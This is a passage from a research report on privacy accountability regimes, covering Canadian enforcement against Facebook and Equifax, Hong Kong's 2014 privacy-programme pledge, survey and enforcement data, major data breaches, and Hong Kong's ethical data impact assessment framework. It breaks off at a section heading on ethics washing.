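In April 2019, the same month as its Facebook report, Therrien's office published findings on the credit bureau Equifax. Hackers had broken into Equifax's American parent company in 2017 and taken the records of more than 140 million people, including about 19,000 Canadians. The Canadian affiliate had been sending customers' data to the parent for processing, and under Canadian law it remained accountable for that data. The office found poor security and inadequate accountability for the data sent to the parent. Unlike Facebook, Equifax Canada signed a compliance agreement, even though the office could not fine it.

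In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's annual report for 2018–2019, *Privacy Law Reform* (2019), Therrien concluded from Facebook, Equifax and other cases that the accountability principle, as the law then framed it, could not protect Canadians from "companies that claim to be accountable, but actually are not". He still thought accountability was important, and he agreed with business that consent was becoming less effective. But he thought that keeping the principle in that form, or giving it a larger role, would be a kind of self-regulation.

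Therrien wanted what he called demonstrable accountability, under which a company would have to prove its good practice to the regulator on request, and the regulator could inspect without waiting for a complaint. He argued for inspection because individuals seldom complain about practices they cannot see, such as the quiz app's. The 2012 guide had already told companies to be ready to show their programmes to a commissioner, but under Therrien's proposal the commissioner could require them to do so.

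Therrien also wanted the power to make orders and impose fines directly. Under the government's narrower proposal, he would first have to persuade the Attorney General to investigate further and take the case to a judge. He argued that both the existing law and this proposal gave companies good reason to ignore his recommendations and "wait it out". Privacy commissioners in Canadian provinces and abroad had told him that powers to order and fine brought "much more cooperation" and that companies corrected faults sooner.

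That last claim is important for understanding what accountability needs in order to work, but the evidence for it is thin. Therrien gave no figures, and regulators who have won new powers are likely to speak well of them. But they are the people who negotiate with companies, some had worked both with and without the powers, and their account fits the contrast between the federal and provincial offices.

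### The case goes to court

Therrien sued Facebook in 2020, and the Federal Court dismissed the case in 2023. As Mondaq explains, Justice Michael Manson held that the commissioner had not met the standard of proof and referred to an "evidentiary vacuum" on whether users had given meaningful consent. The investigators had relied on voluntary requests for information, and Facebook had not answered some of their questions.

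The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in September 2024. It found that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent between 2013 and 2015 and had not adequately supervised the millions of apps it invited onto its platform, according to the radio station CJME. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, appealed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case.

The law firm Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* says the judges must decide what counts as meaningful consent and how far a company must monitor the outside parties to which it discloses personal data. The second question is nearly one about how much the accountability principle requires companies to do. The court heard the appeal on 19 March 2026. Swift (2026), in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*, described Facebook's lawyer as often on the defensive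 during about three hours of argument. CIPPIC (2026), an intervener and the clinic whose 2008 complaint started the dispute, reported that the court reserved judgment. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

If the commissioner wins, the judgment will probably affect how Canadian companies deal with outside developers for years. It will come too late to do much for the people whose data the quiz app collected, because the app lost access to friends' data in 2015.

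The commissioner still has the same powers. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* reports that in August 2026 he had to start again with another company. Google had refused his recommendation to remove certain search results, so he asked the Federal Court to order their removal.

### A new bill and a new promise

The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would make privacy programmes compulsory and allow binding orders. *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*, a briefing by the law firm MLT Aikins, contrasts these orders with the present system of recommendations. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, says the maximum penalty for certain offences would rise to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

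These powers would go to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would take over the regulation of companies from the privacy commissioner. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Geist that the law would take effect only in about 2030, more than a decade after Therrien's report. That assumes Parliament passes the bill, which it failed to do with the previous two.

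So the office still depends on promises, and on 3 December 2026 it published a new one from Meta. People had been complaining that they could not get back into hacked or suspended accounts and that Meta did not answer their appeals. The office raised this with Meta in February 2025. Meta reported improvements, including new recovery pages for hacked accounts and a revised appeals process. The office welcomed them, but the complaints kept increasing, and the commissioner opened an investigation in April 2026.

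In the compliance letter, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) released in full, Meta agrees to use "reasonable efforts" to meet a list of commitments within six months. These include continuing to improve the accuracy of its decisions to disable accounts and making the appeal process easier to find. The letter contains no admission of wrongdoing. In exchange, the commissioner suspends the investigation and will drop it if he is satisfied with the results. If he isn't, he may resume it only after giving Meta written notice and 30 days to fix the problems.

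This arrangement is stricter than the 2009 one. Meta has to report on what it has done, and the commissioner can ask for documents to check. The office can also use complaints as a rough measure of outcomes, and these had already cast doubt on Meta's account of its improvements. But "reasonable efforts" is a weak standard, because a company can make them and still fail. Under present law, a resumed investigation would lead only to more recommendations, and only the Federal Court could compel Meta to comply.

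### Is Facebook a fair test?

Defenders of accountability can fairly reply that two scandals are a biased sample and do not show how the average firm behaves. A grocery chain that quietly drops location tracking from its app does not become the subject of a report of findings. Facebook was also unusual, since its platform existed to share personal data with outsiders and it could afford to litigate for six years. Most businesses would find it cheaper to do as the commissioner asked. Equifax Canada agreed to terms, as did the three public bodies in Denham's examples from British Columbia.

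The official counts don't show whether companies behaved well. In the year Therrien reported on, his office accepted 380 complaints about private companies and examined 315 reports of data breaches, in a country with perhaps a million businesses under the law. Those low numbers could mean that most businesses behaved well, or equally that customers didn't know what was happening to their data, as 622,000 Canadians didn't know about the quiz. Companies also didn't have to report serious breaches to the federal office until November 2018, partway through that year.

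Facebook made its promises three years before the Canadian guide came out, but the guide had been available for more than a year when Kogan launched his app. It set out the very practices that Facebook neglected, such as continuing review and evidence that policies worked in practice. This weakens the further objection that Facebook's failure tells us only about a bare legal principle and not about a full privacy management programme.

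The Facebook case is much stronger evidence, but only of what the Canadian system could do when a large company disagreed with the regulator. Whether Facebook was typical does not matter here, because the commissioner had the same powers over every company. In 2009 the regulator identified the right problem, four years before anyone exploited it, and got a partial fix. When it returned to the issue, it could not make the company accept an audit.

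Finding out about the average firm would take inspections of randomly chosen companies, ideally before and after they set up a programme. The federal office had rarely audited companies and could not inspect them at will. The inspection power Therrien asked for would have let his successors collect that evidence.

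## What followed when Hong Kong companies pledged to run privacy programmes?

Hong Kong should offer better evidence than Canada of how ordinary organisations behave after adopting a privacy programme. An identifiable group of organisations pledged on a known date to run one, and many similar organisations did not. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner could also inspect any organisation's data systems without waiting for a complaint, a power that Canada's federal commissioner was still requesting in 2019.

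### The pledge

The government and 39 organisations, mostly insurers and telecommunications companies, pledged to run privacy programmes at a ceremony on 18 February 2014, the day the privacy commissioner's office (PCPD) released its best practice guide. Allan Chiang, then the commissioner, told them that nobody could manage privacy well if they treated it as a legal matter and left top managers out of it. According to PCPD's *Major Organisations Pledge to Implement Privacy Management Programme* (2014), he called for a "strategic shift from compliance to accountability" and hoped that the signatories would set an example. No bank signed, although the Hong Kong Association of Banks supported the idea.

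PCPD's published list of signatories is a bit less broad than the count suggests. Five insurance groups (AXA, Cigna, FWD, Prudential and QBE) account for 11 of the 25 insurers, and two others are reinsurers, which mostly deal with insurance companies rather than the public. The five organisations from other sectors were two electricity companies, a gas company, the Hospital Authority and Octopus, the city's stored-value payment card company. The government, however, signed for "all bureaux and departments".

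PCPD's announcement gave no deadline and no method for checking whether the signatories kept their word. In 2016 the government agreed with PCPD to hire a consultant to help the Environmental Protection Department, Hongkong Post, and the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, which oversees the privacy commissioner's office, with their programme manuals. In February 2018, four years after the pledge, all three were still reviewing drafts, according to PCPD's *Report on the Work of the office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2018). The consultant's job included refining existing manuals, so they may not have started from nothing. Still, the number of signatories in 2014 showed only how many organisations intended to run programmes.

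### What 26 organisations told the regulator

The best evidence on what Hong Kong organisations built comes from late 2018. A network of privacy regulators runs a coordinated survey each year, called a sweep, and the 2018 theme was accountability. PCPD wrote to 44 organisations in insurance, finance, telecommunications, public utilities and transport, choosing them for their size and the amount of personal data they held. Only 26 replied, some incompletely.

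PCPD's staff looked up the privacy policies on the organisations' websites. For everything else they relied on a questionnaire, in which each organisation marked itself against 12 statements and gave evidence "where possible". Five officers then graded the answers. PCPD's *2018 Study Report on Implementation of Privacy Management Programme by Data Users* (2019) gives these results, among others:

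| What the organisation reported | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| An internal privacy policy | 26 |
| A written procedure for responding to a breach | 25 |
| Written privacy impact assessments before new products or services | 23 |
| A sufficiently senior person in charge of privacy | 19 |
| Comprehensive staff training | 17 |
| A procedure for telling the regulator and the people affected about a breach | 16 |
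| Regular audits of compliance with the law | 13 |
| A full inventory of personal data | 7 |
| Full records of data passed to third parties | 7 |

The low figure for inventories matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the model starts with a company knowing what data it holds. Another 14 organisations had an inventory that left out their own employees' data, four had one covering only certain departments or projects, and one had none. Some thought it impractical to record everything in a large organisation.

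Impact assessments do not make up for this, because companies do them when they launch something new. The hypothetical grocery chain could assess its loyalty app carefully and never look at the records from a loyalty card it had abandoned years before.

PCPD thought that fewer organisations had planned for notifying people about breaches because the law did not require notification. That can only partly explain the gap, because the law did not require impact assessments or a senior privacy officer either, and most of the 26 had both. The rest may be due to the resources each measure requires, since a company can appoint an officer in an afternoon but must go through every system it owns to compile an inventory. Half of the organisations reported no significant difficulty in following the guide, and some of the others complained that they lacked money, expertise and tools.

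Among the difficulties PCPD listed, organisations reported that some employees took privacy less seriously than the rules on money laundering and corruption, because breaking those rules brought serious penalties. Few of the other answers concern how staff behave. PCPD did not record how many organisations reported this, and a company can always blame weak law for its own weak management. But this was awkward to admit to a regulator about one's own staff, which makes it somewhat more believable.

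The high scores probably overstate what the organisations were doing. The 18 that did not reply may have had less to show. If none of them did impact assessments, the share that did would be 23 out of 44, about half, instead of nearly nine in ten. The survey ran in October and November 2018, just as a large data breach at Cathay Pacific, Hong Kong's flagship airline, became public, so every organisation had a reason to look careful. Nobody asked whether an impact assessment had ever changed a project. At least one organisation sent its assessments to a committee for approval, but PCPD did not report how many the committee had turned down.

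Worldwide, 18 regulators contacted 356 organisations for the same sweep. Nearly three quarters of these had someone responsible for data protection, while around a quarter of those that replied had no programme for checking their own performance. PCPD judged that Hong Kong's voluntary programmes compared satisfactorily with those in places where the law contained the accountability principle. I would not rely on that comparison, because each regulator could set its own grading criteria and chose its own organisations, and PCPD had chosen large ones.

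### Did investigations really fall from 106 to one?

A regulator that expects companies to look after privacy themselves might investigate them less. In 2018 the South China Morning Post's *Why Hong Kong privacy watchdog has all but given up on investigating* reported that PCPD opened 106 investigations on its own initiative in 2014 and one in 2017. PCPD's reports to legislators match the article's figures for 2016 and 2017. The series below adds PCPD's counts for 2012 and 2013, and its count for 2018 from PCPD (2019).

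| Year | Investigations on PCPD's own initiative | Compliance checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9 | 161 |
| 2013 | 19 | 208 |
| 2014 | 106 | 219 |
| 2015 | 76 | 279 |
| 2016 | 4 | 259 |
| 2017 | 1 | 253 |
| 2018 | 4 | 289 |

The number of investigations did fall, but measuring from 2014 exaggerates the drop. PCPD opened only nine investigations in 2012 and 19 in 2013, and a campaign against a single common practice could explain the jump in 2014. Measured from 2012 and 2013, the number fell from between nine and 19 a year to between one and four.

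PCPD may also have relabelled some investigations as compliance checks, but this can explain at most a third of the drop in investigations. Between 2014 and 2017, investigations fell by 105 and checks rose by 34. In a check, PCPD staff ask an organisation what happened and recommend improvements. In a formal investigation, the commissioner can summon witnesses, seize evidence and hold public hearings, and can then serve an enforcement notice, which it is a crime to ignore.

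The larger change was that PCPD almost stopped taking cases past the first stage. Enforcement notices fell from 90 in 2014 to 67, then six, then three. The commissioner can serve a notice after investigating a complaint or after an investigation he started himself, so complaint cases do not seem to have made up for the fall. The government bureau that oversees PCPD told lawmakers that a first-stage check used about as many resources as an investigation. If so, PCPD may have been establishing much the same facts as before. But when a case ended with a check, the public did not learn whether the organisation had broken the law, and the organisation did not receive an order.

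Stephen Wong, who succeeded Chiang in August 2015, agreed that the strategy had changed. He said that most breaches were unintentional and that most organisations now cooperated and fixed the problem at once, so his office had moved from "name and shame" to helping them limit the damage. In 2018 he also published an ethics framework for companies' use of data. Staffing may also have contributed to the change. The South China Morning Post's *Mass exodus of staff at Hong Kong privacy commission since 2015* described heavy turnover, and a year into Wong's term the head of enforcement moved to corporate support.

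Investigations peaked in the year of the pledge and fell sharply two years later, under a new commissioner. This timing does not fit the idea that the pledge replaced enforcement. Wong justified the change by how organisations behaved after a breach, and did not claim that those with a privacy programme deserved gentler treatment.

Chiang, who had organised the pledge, became the best-known critic of the change. After the Cathay breach he complained that in a compliance check PCPD makes recommendations, "then the case is closed", without saying whether the company broke the law (Lum, *Cathay Pacific data leak warrants formal investigation, Hong Kong ex-privacy chief says*). He evidently did not think that his "shift from compliance to accountability" meant fewer investigations. The episode shows how easily enforcement can weaken alongside a voluntary programme, since a change of commissioner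 was enough.

Wong replied in the South China Morning Post's *Row over Cathay Pacific data leak rumbles on* that checks had also come before investigations in Chiang's time, and that a falling crime rate does not mean the police have stopped trying. Reported breaches were rising, however, from 89 in 2016 to 106 in 2017 and 129 in 2018. Reporting was voluntary, so the rise is ambiguous, and complaints fell by 17% in 2017 if one very large incident is excluded. Wong wanted more staff and stronger powers, and Lum reported that his office would remain an "enterprise-friendly" regulator until he had them.

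### Two breaches outside the pledge

The two biggest company cases of 2018 were Cathay Pacific and Hong Kong Broadband Network, an internet provider. Neither company had signed the pledge, so neither can show that the pledge failed. Hong Kong Broadband is useful for a different reason, which is that it already had much of what a privacy programme consists of. PCPD's *Intrusion into a Customer Database* (2019) describes how it lost the data anyway:

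1. In 2012 the company moved its customer records to a new system and forgot to delete the old database, which stayed on its internal network for more than five years without encryption or security updates.
2. An outside consultant and the company's own auditors reviewed its security in 2014 and again in 2017. Neither review turned up the old database.
3. On 30 March 2018 a hacker got in with the login of a software developer. Under company policy staff had to change their passwords every three months, but the computers did not enforce this and the developer had not done it.
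4. The hacker found the database and spent a week in April copying from it. It held data on about 380,000 customers and applicants, including identity card numbers and some credit card details.
5. Staff noticed on 16 April, because a server was running low on disk space.

The company had an information technology policy, staff training on privacy law, outside audits and a payment-card security certificate. It promised in its public privacy statement to purge unnecessary data periodically. If PCPD had sent it the sweep questionnaire in 2017, it could have answered most of the questions respectably. An accurate inventory would probably have exposed the problem, and the 26 organisations did worst on inventories.

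The company changed its conduct only after the breach. At first it claimed that tax law obliged it to keep the old records. Within a week it admitted that it had misread the law, and it then cut the time it kept former customers' data from three years to six months, provided they owed nothing. Unlike the sweep, this case provides evidence of outcomes, but the hack and two press conferences caused the change. Ten months later PCPD served an enforcement notice that gave the company 90 days to write and implement deletion procedures.

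The hackers reached the data of about 9.4 million Cathay passengers. The airline spotted suspicious activity in March 2018 and told PCPD in October. Wong opened a formal investigation on 5 November, within days of Chiang's criticism, though he had already rejected the suggestion that he would stop at a check. In PCPD's *Cathay Data Breach Incident* (2019), he found that the airline had no effective inventory of the personal data it held, scanned an internet-facing server for weaknesses only once a year, and had kept identity card numbers it no longer needed. He ordered it to bring in independent security experts and delete those numbers.

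The Privacy Commissioner could not act on Cathay's seven-month delay in disclosing the breach, because no law required the company to report it. Even if Cathay ignored his enforcement notice, the maximum penalty was a fine of HK$50,000 (about US$6,400) and two years in prison. The fine would have been roughly half a Hong Kong cent per affected passenger.

### When signatories failed

The only investigation that PCPD opened on its own initiative in 2017 was into the Registration and Electoral Office, a government department that had signed the pledge. The office had lost two laptops containing personal data on 3.78 million voters, and 1,968 people complained.

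The clearest finding against a signatory came in 2024 and concerned the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department. During 14 Covid-19 testing operations in 2022, the department used an online form to collect people's names, addresses, identity card numbers, vaccination status and test results. After the operations ended, it told the contractor that it would not renew the contract and assumed that the data would be deleted when the contract expired in February 2023. In April 2024 PCPD told the department that anyone could read the records of more than 17,000 people online without a password.

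Ada Chung, by then the commissioner, found that the department had broken the rules on retention and security, and served an enforcement notice. Marketing-Interactive's *HK privacy watchdog slams EMSD over data leak involving 17,000 residents* reports that the department had no written policy on how long to keep the data, never clearly asked the contractor to delete it, and never checked that it had been deleted. Written retention rules and control over contractors are standard parts of the programme the government had promised ten years earlier. The department set up the testing in an emergency, which partly excuses the failures in 2022 but does little to excuse those in the following two years.

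One department's failure is weak evidence about the dozens of others, and because the pledge covered the whole government, some department was bound to fail over ten years. But the failure does show that signing the pledge did not guarantee a working programme.

A wave of hacking in late 2026 affected several signatories, but these cases are much weaker evidence. *Octopus Breach Exposes About 600,000 Payee Records* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that Octopus lost about 600,000 records of people who had received payments, along with copies of identity documents from about 700 applicants. ChinaTechNews reported breaches of two systems under the Leisure and Cultural Services Department (*AI-Driven Cyberattacks Hit Hong Kong Government Ticketing System, Hospital and Major Firms*, 2026). One was a ticketing platform with about 1.3 million users, which a contractor owned and ran. The other was a booking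 system for sports facilities, where the breach involved about 90,000 old accounts and exposed some 1,500 names.

The commissioner had published no findings on these breaches by early December. Hackers were attacking all kinds of organisations in the same weeks, and officials blamed AI tools that had cut the time needed to break into a network from weeks or months to under half an hour. A well-run programme might not have kept the hackers out, but it should have limited what they found once inside. Keeping 90,000 old accounts on a system is uncomfortably close to what happened at Hong Kong Broadband.

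### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Testing whether the pledge had any effect would require comparing signatories with similar organisations that did not sign, before and after February 2014. Insurers would be a natural place to start, because 25 signed and others did not. A researcher could measure, for example, how long each company kept former customers' data, or how many projects it altered after an impact assessment. If the signatories improved more than the others, the pledge might be the reason.

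The figures from before 2014 are essential, because careful companies were probably the most willing to sign. Even a good result could have other explanations. AXA's Hong Kong insurers, for instance, belong to a French group that had to prepare for the EU's new privacy law regardless of the Hong Kong pledge.

The complaint statistics that the PCPD already published are not enough to judge whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The PCPD broke complaints down by industry (210 against financial firms in 2017, 79 against telecommunications companies) but not by whether a company had signed the pledge. Companies with more customers will also attract more complaints.

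PCPD knew who had signed and who had answered the 2018 sweep, so it could have made a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories among the 26 respondents. It published only combined results, explaining that the sweep was a research exercise and that disclosing individual findings would be inappropriate. That is a good reason not to name companies but a weaker reason not to publish an average for each group, although with groups this small some readers might have guessed the companies' identities.

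PCPD could also have inspected 20 signatories and 20 comparable organisations, all picked at random, instead of relying on companies' descriptions of themselves. In December 2017 it published an inspection of an estate agency's data system, with recommendations drawn from the elements of a privacy management programme. Forty such inspections would have been a lot of work for an office with 69 staff, but it was also carrying out more than 250 compliance checks a year. PCPD does not seem to have tried this, and no outside researcher appears to have published such a comparison.

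### Law reform in 2026

Wong had already argued in his Hong Kong Broadband report that the government should review whether to fine companies for breaking the privacy principles, not only for ignoring a notice. When the Cathay findings came out in June 2019, the government promised to consider breach notification when updating the law (Hong Kong Government, *Government notes PCPD report on Cathay Pacific data breach incident*, 2019). More than seven years later, companies still did not have to report breaches. In July 2026, security experts were again calling for fines (Yau, *Fine firms for data breaches, Hong Kong cybersecurity experts urge*, 2026).

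The privacy commissioner (PCPD) received 339 breach reports between January and 29 November 2026, against 246 in the whole of 2025, according to 李's Chinese business newspaper article *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件* (2026). The wave of hacks prompted the government to announce 18 measures on 30 November, summarised by its news service in *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (香港政府新聞網, 2026). Several of them need changes to the privacy law. Organisations and their contractors would have to report breaches within a fixed time and tell the people affected, and organisations would also have to write a policy on how long they keep personal data. The commissioner could investigate contractors directly and impose fines without going to court.

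The PCPD had recommended retention policies since its 2014 guide, but Hong Kong Broadband and the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department both lacked a proper one. The government has not proposed making the rest of the programme compulsory, so privacy officers, inventories and impact assessments would apparently remain voluntary. It plans to consult a Legislative Council panel on the amendments on 21 December 2026.

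## Did ethical data impact assessments change decisions?

In October 2018, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a second voluntary programme. Its main tool was the ethical data impact assessment, which asks whether a lawful use of data is also fair and beneficial to everyone affected. The city's banking regulator soon encouraged banks to adopt it. There is almost no evidence on whether the assessments changed what any company did.

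### Lawful but unwelcome

Hong Kong's privacy law relies heavily on notice and consent. A company generally needs a person's express and voluntary agreement to use their personal data for a new purpose. Stephen Wong, then the privacy commissioner, argued in the foreword to PCPD's *Ethical Accountability Framework for Hong Kong, China* that this was no longer enough. He said a company that analyses large amounts of data often can't predict what it will find, so it can't tell people in advance what they are agreeing to.

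The law also covers only personal data. An insurer could study anonymised records, find that people in certain districts claim more often, and raise its prices there. The study would probably fall outside the law, even though it affected what customers paid.

Wong hoped that ethics could close the gap between what the law allowed and what people expected. As evidence of the gap, he cited a recent incident at a social media platform he did not name. If he meant Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, it was a weak example, because the Canadian commissioners later found that Facebook had broken the law.

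Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversaw privacy in the EU's own institutions, also called for a "new digital ethics" in 2015. He appointed an Ethics Advisory Group of outside experts, which reported in January 2018. The group discussed ideas such as human dignity but did not give companies a procedure to follow. Wong quoted with approval a passage in which Buttarelli wanted "stronger enforcement" as well as ethics.

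Privacy regulators from around the world met in Brussels in October 2018 and adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI. Wong (2019), in *Accountability and Ethics in Hong Kong*, lists its six principles: fairness, continued vigilance, systems that people can understand, ethics by design, more power for individuals, and less bias. The regulators also called for common international rules on governing AI, according to Cassidy, Birch and colleagues, lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. They set up a permanent working group, which the French, EU and Hong Kong regulators co-chaired. But the declaration placed no legal duty on any company. France's regulator had earlier proposed a national platform for auditing algorithms, which might have let outsiders test companies' systems, but the six principles include nothing that concrete.

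### Three values that a company could change

Wong's office commissioned its framework from the Information Accountability Foundation, a business-supported research group that had been promoting ethical reviews and had already run a *Big Data Assessment* project for Canadian companies (2017). IAPP's *Are Your Privacy Impact Assessments Stuck in the 1970s* describes a conference workshop where the foundation's executive director, Martin Abrams, warned of "reticence risk", the risk that a company decides against using data because it is uncertain. So the foundation was also worried that companies would use too little data, and an ethical assessment might make a company more willing to go ahead.

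Wong thanked 23 organisations for commenting on the drafts. The published list of business participants includes Cathay Pacific, Octopus, Prudential, Microsoft and the credit bureau TransUnion. The report mentions no consumer or privacy group at that stage, although the president of the World Privacy Forum spoke at the Brussels launch, according to the Information Accountability Foundation (2018).

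The framework has three values:

- **Respectful:** the company considers everyone with an interest in the data and what they would expect. It can explain its decisions, and people can question them and appeal.
- **Beneficial:** the company defines the benefits, identifies and reduces the risks, and weighs whatever risk remains against the benefits.
- **Fair:** the company avoids actions that seem inappropriate, offensive or discriminatory, checks its models for bias, and uses no more data than the job needs.

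A company may change these values to suit its culture, as long as they stay consistent with the law. The foundation wanted each company to work out its own values instead of restating legal rules.

In Wong's example of how to put fairness into practice, a bank would first adopt the principle that no customer should lose access to banking because of inaccurate profiling. It would then set a policy that a person reviews any automated decision that harms a customer. An auditor could check whether the bank followed that policy, so it is a firmer commitment than anything in the assessment itself.

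### Pricing insurance from fitness data

The model assessment is in a companion document, PCPD's *Data Stewardship Accountability, Data Impact Assessments and Oversight Models*. A company first decides how much assessment each project needs. A project that closely resembles one already assessed may need no further assessment, and a simple one may need only a privacy impact assessment. A company should consider adding an ethical assessment for complex projects, such as those that profile people or make automated decisions about them.

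Suppose a medical insurer gives a discount to customers who share data from a fitness tracker. It now wants to use their steps, sleep and heart rate to predict who will claim and set each customer's renewal price accordingly. Suppose also that customers agreed to this in the small print and that the pricing is legal. The ethical data impact assessment has four parts.

1. **Purpose.** The insurer's team writes down what the project is for, which laws apply and who has the final say. It could describe the aim as rewarding healthy habits or as charging more to people who are likely to fall ill. Both descriptions fit the product, and the team picks one.
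2. **Data.** The team lists the data, where it came from and how accurate it is. It separates data that customers gave the insurer from data that a device observed and from data that the insurer inferred. A prediction that somebody will need heart surgery is inferred, and the customer may not know it exists. The team also names the other parties affected and their likely concerns, but it doesn't have to ask them.
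3. **Impact.** The team describes the benefits and risks to individuals, groups and society. It considers whether customers would be surprised, and whether it could reach the same goal with less data, for example by offering a discount for an annual check-up. It then rates how significant and how likely the benefits and risks are, and how well its safeguards work. Each rating is 1 (low), 3 (medium) or 5 (high). The insurer's own profits do not count towards the score.
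4. **Decision.** The insurer considers whether the project fits its own values and those of society, then decides to go ahead, stop or adjust the design.

The foundation left most of the arithmetic to each company. One simple method is to multiply significance by likelihood, subtract the benefit from the risk, and then subtract the rating for safeguards. A result above zero would mean that the risks outweigh the benefits. Two employees could assess the same product like this:

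| | Product manager | Privacy officer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (significance × likelihood) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Risk (significance × likelihood) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Safeguards | 3 | 3 |
| Result (risk − benefit − safeguards) | −9 | 7 |
| Decision | Go ahead | Stop or redesign |

The product manager and the privacy officer differ on only two ratings, which the product manager scores as medium and the privacy officer as high. The product manager is thinking about the average customer, who would pay slightly more or less, while the privacy officer is thinking about a woman with a heart condition who rarely walks far and whose premium would rise every year. The framework has no rule for choosing between their views, and the insurer also decides what score is too high and who makes the final decision. If the head of sales makes it, the product will probably launch.

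The assessment could still be useful. Without it, the insurer might never have considered the woman with the heart condition once customers had agreed to the small print. Someone might also notice that the check-up discount would cost less and upset fewer people. But the insurer, like the grocery chain with its app, could complete the assessment and launch the product unchanged.

### Who checks the assessment?

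The foundation recognised that people might not trust a company's assessment of its own project, so it wrote a second set of questions for whoever oversees the process. This could be the company's internal auditors or an outside consulting firm, as long as they did not carry out the assessments. The questions fall into seven groups:

1. Is somebody clearly responsible for the results?
2. Has the company turned its values into policies?
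3. Does it consider ethics when it designs products?
4. Does it use ethical assessments, and do they work?
5. Does it review projects after launch?
6. Can the people affected get explanations and appeal?
7. Is the company open about how it uses data and weighs benefits against risks?

The overseers have no authority over individual assessments. The foundation wanted them to look for a pattern, because repeated errors in weighing risks and benefits would suggest a faulty process. The insurer's auditors could therefore report that the company tended to underrate risks, but could not block the fitness pricing.

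The report treats a completed ethical assessment as the proof that the company carried one out. This is purely output evidence. One question in the fifth group is better because it covers whether a project achieved what the company expected and whether harms fell. If the insurer answered it by comparing what sick customers paid before and after the change, the insurer would have outcome evidence, though it would not have to publish the answer.

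*Assembling Accountability*, from the technology research institute Data & Society, lists ten components that impact assessments have in common, including public access, public consultation and a forum, meaning a body to which the company answers. The Hong Kong framework is weak on all three. Under it, a company should publicise its values and be ready to show its assessments to regulators, but it doesn't have to publish the assessments or consult the people affected. A regulator who disagreed with the insurer's assessment would also have had no ethical rule to enforce.

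### How many companies used it?

Banks came under the most pressure to use the framework, although none had signed the 2014 pledge. In May 2019 their supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), encouraged them to adopt it when developing financial technology. Cassidy and colleagues thought this arguably raised the framework's legal status for banks, though it was not binding, because the HKMA would probably consider it during inspections.

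Six months later, in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), the banking regulator, HKMA, told banks to "pay regard to" the framework. The circular also set more specific expectations, such as that banks should validate their models before launch and let customers request a review of automated decisions. HKMA (2024) reprinted these principles, so the regulator evidently still stood by them. The 2024 publication did not report how many banks had carried out an ethical assessment.

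In 2020, a University of Hong Kong team surveyed organisations for the privacy commissioner (PCPD). The summary of *Survey of Data User Attitudes on Personal Data Privacy Protection 2020* (PCPD, 2021) gives no figure for ethical assessments, but only 14.1% of the 227 respondents had ever done an ordinary privacy impact assessment. The ethical version was meant to supplement the ordinary one, so it was probably rarer still. The response rate was low, and many respondents were tiny firms that may have needed neither. Even so, half of all respondents rated their privacy management programme at 6 or more out of 10, which suggests that companies' descriptions of their own programmes are not very reliable.

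The commissioner's office then issued guidance on AI in August 2021, which kept the three values and added seven principles, including human oversight and fairness, according to ITU's *U4SSC Case study Hong Kong, China*. In 2024 the office published a model framework for organisations that use AI. Mondaq's *HKMA Enhanced Consumer Protection in the Use of GenAI by Authorized Institutions* describes the framework as an extension of the 2021 guidance that also outlined how the office would investigate a data breach involving AI.

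The office (PCPD) has since checked organisations' use of AI three times. The figures come from its reports *Implications of the Development or Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025), and from a 2026 report with the same title as the 2025 one.

| Organisations that | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
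| PCPD checked | 28 | 60 | 60 |
| used AI | 21 | 48 | 57 |
| handled personal data with AI | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| did a privacy impact assessment first | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| broke the privacy law, as far as PCPD found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About four in five organisations that handled personal data with AI did a privacy impact assessment, and that share hardly changed between rounds. PCPD did not report a figure for ethical assessments. In 2025 and 2026, all 24 did some form of risk assessment, and the main factors they considered included the AI system's effect on individuals and the community. Ethical assessments also cover those effects, so organisations may still be doing part of an ethical assessment without calling it one. In both years, 15 of the 24 had consulted PCPD's advice on AI. The documents PCPD listed included the 2021 guidance but not the 2018 framework.

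The absence of legal breaches is weak evidence that nobody was treated unfairly. The framework was meant to address lawful uses of data that people would object to, which a check for legal breaches would miss.

The number of organisations that kept personal data they had collected through AI fell from 19 of the 24 in 2025 to seven in 2026. This drop may mostly reflect the kinds of organisation that PCPD chose rather than a change in conduct. The 2026 round covered more industries, and 13 of its 24 organisations used personal data in their AI systems but did not collect any through AI.

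Larger samples look less encouraging. DPEX Network, a site for data protection professionals, describes a study of the latest annual and sustainability reports of more than 2,500 companies listed in Hong Kong. Almost 90% mentioned AI, but fewer than 20% disclosed a structured system for governing it. Some of the others may have had one without disclosing it.

The government adopted a similar approach for its own projects and offers it to other organisations. The Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) contains a template for assessing the impact of an AI application, and a steering committee should consider the result before approving the system. This improves on the 2018 model because somebody outside the project team has to sign off. A committee of ethics advisers, which may include outsiders, is optional.

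Web searches for usage surveys, evaluations and pilot results of the 2018 framework found no study linking an ethical data impact assessment to a company's decision to change or cancel a project. The Information Accountability Foundation (2020) did claim success for the wider approach, profiling companies that it credited with going "beyond legal compliance". This is weak evidence, because the foundation had designed the approach and wanted other companies to adopt it.

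### Ethics washing

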